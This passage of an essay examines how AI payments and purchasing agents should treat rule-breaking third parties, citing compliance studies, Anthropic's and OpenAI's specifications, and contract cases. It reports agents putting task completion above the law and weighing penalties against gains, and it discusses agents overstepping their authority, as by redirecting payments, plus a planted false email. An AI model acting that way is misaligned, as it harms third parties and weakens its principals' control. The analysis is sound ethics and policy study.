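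Other studies have found similar weaknesses. *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) reports that agents tend to put completing a task ahead of legal limits. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), from the Georgia Institute of Technology, tested 12 models under identical conditions and found a gap of 46 percentage points between the most and least compliant. Financial incentives and demands from managers each caused many breaches. Stating the penalty for a breach could make compliance worse, because agents then weighed the penalty against the gain instead of treating the law as a duty. O'Keefe and colleagues expect an AI henchman to treat the law in this way.

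All these studies measure whether the agent itself complies, not how it treats someone who has broken a rule. One LARA scenario comes closer, because it gives a customer service agent the chance to exploit an elderly person's confusion to sell an upgrade, but that customer has broken no rule. An agent could pass every test and still pay into a closed account without telling anyone, or fail many of them and be very helpful to careless suppliers.

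Researchers could measure this care by running the payments case in two versions, both with the closed account and the $40,000 loss, but with the supplier using the correct portal in only one. If an agent raised the problem in 90 of 100 runs when the supplier had followed the procedure and in 60 of 100 when it hadn't, the breach would have lowered the rate by 30 percentage points. The researchers would also need a version in which the account was open, because an agent that queries every invoice would otherwise get a perfect score.

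### What developers' specifications ask

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* sets out the values and behaviour that the company wants from its general-access Claude models. Claude's principals are Anthropic, the businesses that build products with Claude, and users. Anthropic wants Claude to treat other people with decency and care, and not to harm or deceive them on a principal's behalf. It distinguishes causing harm from stepping in to prevent harm that Claude hasn't been asked to address, and it thinks Claude's role should place many limits on stepping in.

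These passages support having the payments agent mention the closed account, but they more strongly support telling the manufacturer than contacting the supplier without permission. They don't address whether a third party's breach should reduce the care Claude shows that party. A user's bad intentions can be a reason for Claude to refuse help it would otherwise give, because helping would mean taking part in wrongdoing. Refusing for this reason doesn't imply that the user's safety matters less.

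Anthropic wants Claude to follow conscience and professional norms as well as the law, so that it doesn't do something terrible just because the law allows it. If someone's life is at risk, Claude must at least refer the user to emergency services or give basic safety information, even if the business that deployed it has restricted what it may discuss. This rule works well when the user is the one in danger or can get help, but it doesn't settle what an AI purchasing agent should do if workers in a supplier's warehouse are in danger and its user ignores the warning.

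OpenAI revised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't address, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm now includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and acting with care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected. Neither definition is limited to illegal harm or makes an exception for people who have broken a rule. The supplier's loss is foreseeable, so both definitions support raising it.

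The manufacturer may be able to override that. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that OpenAI moved its principle on controlling and communicating side effects from the root level, which users can't change, to the user level, which they can. A finance director could therefore tell the agent not to report suppliers' mistakes. The rule against breaking the law is harder to override because it remains at the root level. The Model Spec therefore protects strangers' legal rights more strongly than it protects strangers from foreseeable but lawful losses.

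When users break OpenAI's rules, the company mainly restricts what they can do. Under its *Usage policies* (2026), they may lose access to its services or face other penalties. The policies also say that the company's rules do not replace legal, professional or ethical obligations. The Model Spec separates what the model does from what its users do. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* describes how the company replaced a rule against promoting or facilitating illegal activity with a narrower one against actively breaking the law. When someone was in immediate danger, the 2025 versions of the Model Spec allowed the model to urge caution and suggest emergency services, but not to contact the authorities itself unless the user asked it to.

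THE Journal (2026) reports in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* that Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct in September but was not yet using it in training. The draft ranks human control above a model's capability, autonomy and task completion, and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. This ranking would stop a payments agent from choosing a different account on its own initiative. It gives the agent no reason to avoid querying the finance director, because a query leaves people fully in control.

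### When the principal would profit from silence

So far the manufacturer has had nothing to lose by helping. Suppose instead that the invoice is for $40,000 and the contract cancels the debt unless the supplier submits a correct invoice within 90 days. The deadline is Friday. If the agent warns the supplier, the manufacturer will have to pay $40,000 that it could otherwise keep.

Contract law sometimes stops people from profiting from a mistake they have noticed. In *Hartog v Colin and Shields* (1939), London merchants offered to sell 30,000 Argentine hare skins. Traders normally priced skins by the piece, as the two sides had in their earlier discussions, but the merchants mistakenly quoted prices per pound. There were about three skins to a pound, so the price was roughly a third of what they meant to charge. The buyer accepted and sued when the merchants refused to deliver. The judge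 held that the buyer must have realised there was a mistake and could not take advantage of it, so there was no binding contract.

The merchants had been careless and the buyer had broken no rule by accepting, but the court still didn't let the buyer keep the benefit. However, that case is about the terms of an offer, whereas the manufacturer and its supplier already have a contract. English law also has no general rule that people must correct each other's mistakes. In *Smith v Hughes* (1871), a man bought new oats thinking they were old. The court said the seller did not have to correct him unless the seller knew he thought old oats were part of the bargain.

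An American case is closer to the supplier's situation. In *Market Street Associates v. Frey* (1991), a lease let the tenant buy the property, apparently well below its market value, if the landlord refused to discuss financing improvements. The tenant asked for financing without mentioning this clause, the landlord refused, and the tenant tried to buy. A federal appeals court sent the case back for a trial on whether the tenant had meant to trick the landlord. Judge Richard Posner explained that people may profit from knowing the market better than the other side, but that deliberately exploiting the other side's oversight about its rights under the contract can breach the duty of good faith.

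The supplier has made the same kind of oversight, because it doesn't realise it is about to lose its right to payment. Under American law, a manufacturer that notices this and waits for Friday could lose in court. English law protects the supplier less. It has no general duty to perform contracts in good faith, although courts find one in some long-term agreements. A law-following agent might therefore have to object to staying silent under one contract but not under another.

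The agent still shouldn't warn the supplier without asking. Doing so would give up $40,000 of the manufacturer's money, and a human employee who did that secretly would probably breach the duty of loyalty. The agent should tell the finance director that the invoice is defective, that the supplier seems not to know, and that keeping quiet may be unlawful as well as unfair. Agency law supports this, because agents generally have to pass on facts that their principals would want to know.

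If the director decides to wait for the deadline, the approaches differ. An AI henchman would keep quiet if the expected gain exceeded the legal risk. If the manufacturer had a 30 per cent chance of losing in court, and losing would cost it the $40,000 plus $20,000 in legal fees, silence would be worth $40,000 − 0.3 × $60,000 = $22,000 on average, ignoring any damage to the manufacturer's reputation. A law-following agent would refuse to help set the trap if it judged that doing so was illegal. Under Anthropic's approach, the agent could also decline because the plan was unfair. Under OpenAI's approach, the agent would give more weight to the director's lawful instructions, though it could still state its objection. Whatever the director decides, the agent shouldn't lie. If the supplier asks whether the invoice is in order, saying yes would be deception, which the law generally treats much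 more severely than silence.

Smaller costs are more common. In the original case, the contract might give the manufacturer a 2 per cent discount, worth $1,200, for paying today, and the manufacturer might lose it if the agent waits for a reply. The agent should ask the manufacturer before giving up the discount, because the money is the manufacturer's. Losing $1,200 to save the supplier $40,000 is a good trade overall, and many managers would agree to it, especially if the supplier promised to honour the discount.

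### When the question would reveal a confidence

Suppose the manufacturer is secretly considering buying the supplier. The supplier's owner has shared the company's bank records under a confidentiality agreement, and the agent learns from those records that the account is closed. The supplier's billing staff don't know about the possible sale. If the agent tells them which account is closed and how it found out, the agent could reveal the talks.

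A neutral question may avoid the problem. If the manufacturer confirms bank details whenever an invoice arrives outside the portal, the agent can send the usual request without revealing anything. If someone asks why, it can decline to explain rather than invent a reason. This works only if the request is routine. If the manufacturer has never asked before, the question might make the billing staff suspicious.

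In that case the agent should refer the matter to someone at the manufacturer who already knows about the talks. That person could raise it with the supplier's owner, who also knows about them. The approaches mostly agree, because disclosure would breach a contract and betray the principal's trust to prevent a financial loss. They could disagree if nobody who knew about the talks was available before Friday. An agent that acted on its own estimate of the overall good might reveal the secret if it thought the talks would survive. The published specifications give much more weight to the agent staying within its authority.

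Danger to life can justify breaching a confidence. In *W v Egdell* (1990), the English Court of Appeal held that a psychiatrist had acted lawfully when he gave the authorities his confidential report on how dangerous a patient was, because public safety outweighed the patient's privacy. Saving a company's deposit is not a comparable reason. But if the confidential records showed that the supplier was storing solvent next to a heater, the manufacturer would have a strong reason to warn the people in the warehouse, even if the warning exposed the talks.

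### Ethical judgement and authority

One argument for giving agents broad ethical judgement is that contracts and specifications, like traffic codes, can't cover every situation. People also depend on small acts of consideration that the law doesn't require, such as a clerk phoning about a wrong account number. If agents take over most payments and do only what the law requires of their principals, businesses could lose many of these informal protections without anyone deciding to remove them.

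An agent that acts on its own view of what is good for other people may give away things that don't belong to it. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal and that its models should not pursue that goal autonomously. If OpenAI trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". OpenAI wants models to follow a chain of command instead, even if some people disagree with the result in a particular case.

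This worry is more serious at scale, because thousands of businesses may use the same model and get the same mistaken generosity, while a clerk who is too generous to suppliers affects only one company. Agents can also misread a situation. A coding agent might find that a contractor has broken the rules by leaving a password in a public file. If the agent changes the password to protect the contractor, it might shut down a service that hospitals or shops depend on. Telling the contractor would be safer, and an agent without permission to do that could tell its own principal.

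These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because an agent can have wide judgement about what to mention but little authority to act on it. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI's new Spec warns the model against "substituting its own judgment" for the user's but encourages it to raise consequences the user may have overlooked. Anthropic similarly wants Claude to express disagreement by voicing concerns, suggesting alternatives, asking for further authorisation or declining to take part. Under either approach, an agent that notices a stranger is about to lose $40,000 would not overstep its role by telling its principal.

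The payments case shows how much safer it is to ask than to act. Suppose the agent finds another account in the supplier's old records and is 95 per cent sure that it is the right one. If it sends the $60,000 there, it has a 5 per cent chance of paying the wrong person, an expected loss of up to

0.05 × $60,000 = $3,000

A query can save the deposit without this risk, as long as somebody answers in time. If the agent has misread the letter and the original account is still open, the query takes up only a minute of the supplier's time.

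Frequent questions do take up a manager's time. An agent that handles 2,000 invoices a month and asks the manager about 5 per cent of them would raise 100 questions. At three minutes each, these would take five hours, and the manager might start approving invoices without reading them. The agent therefore needs to judge which problems are worth raising. In the October 2025 version of the Spec, OpenAI (2025) recommended clarifying questions for actions that are sensitive to assumptions about the user's goals. This covers mistakes that affect the user, but a company also needs to decide how large a loss to somebody else justifies an interruption.

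A standing permission would avoid most of these questions. The manufacturer could authorise its agent to tell suppliers about obvious errors whenever this costs the manufacturer nothing and reveals no confidential information. The agent could write to the supplier directly and refer only the harder cases to a manager. The permission shouldn't depend on whether the supplier has followed the invoicing procedure, because suppliers who make procedural mistakes are the most likely to need the message.

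Referring a matter to a person works less well when that person doesn't answer or doesn't care. For a lost deposit, the agent can reasonably stop after the referral, because the harm is financial, the supplier can check its own bank details, and the decision belongs to the manufacturer. Stopping is much harder to accept if the agent has read about the solvent next to the heater and the finance director tells it to forget the email. In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic wanted Claude to rule out unauthorised reporting of wrongdoing to outsiders for the time being, partly because it did not think Claude's judgement was good enough yet. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Spec also barred models from contacting outsiders on their own initiative.

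Such limits are sensible while agents still misread evidence and an outsider could plant a false email to trigger an alarm. But they can leave workers in danger when a warning would take a few seconds. A company can solve much of this problem by authorising its agents in advance to warn the people in danger, or a named safety officer, about credible threats to life. The agent would then be following its principal's instructions when it sent the warning, and a manager who didn't want to get involved couldn't stop it.
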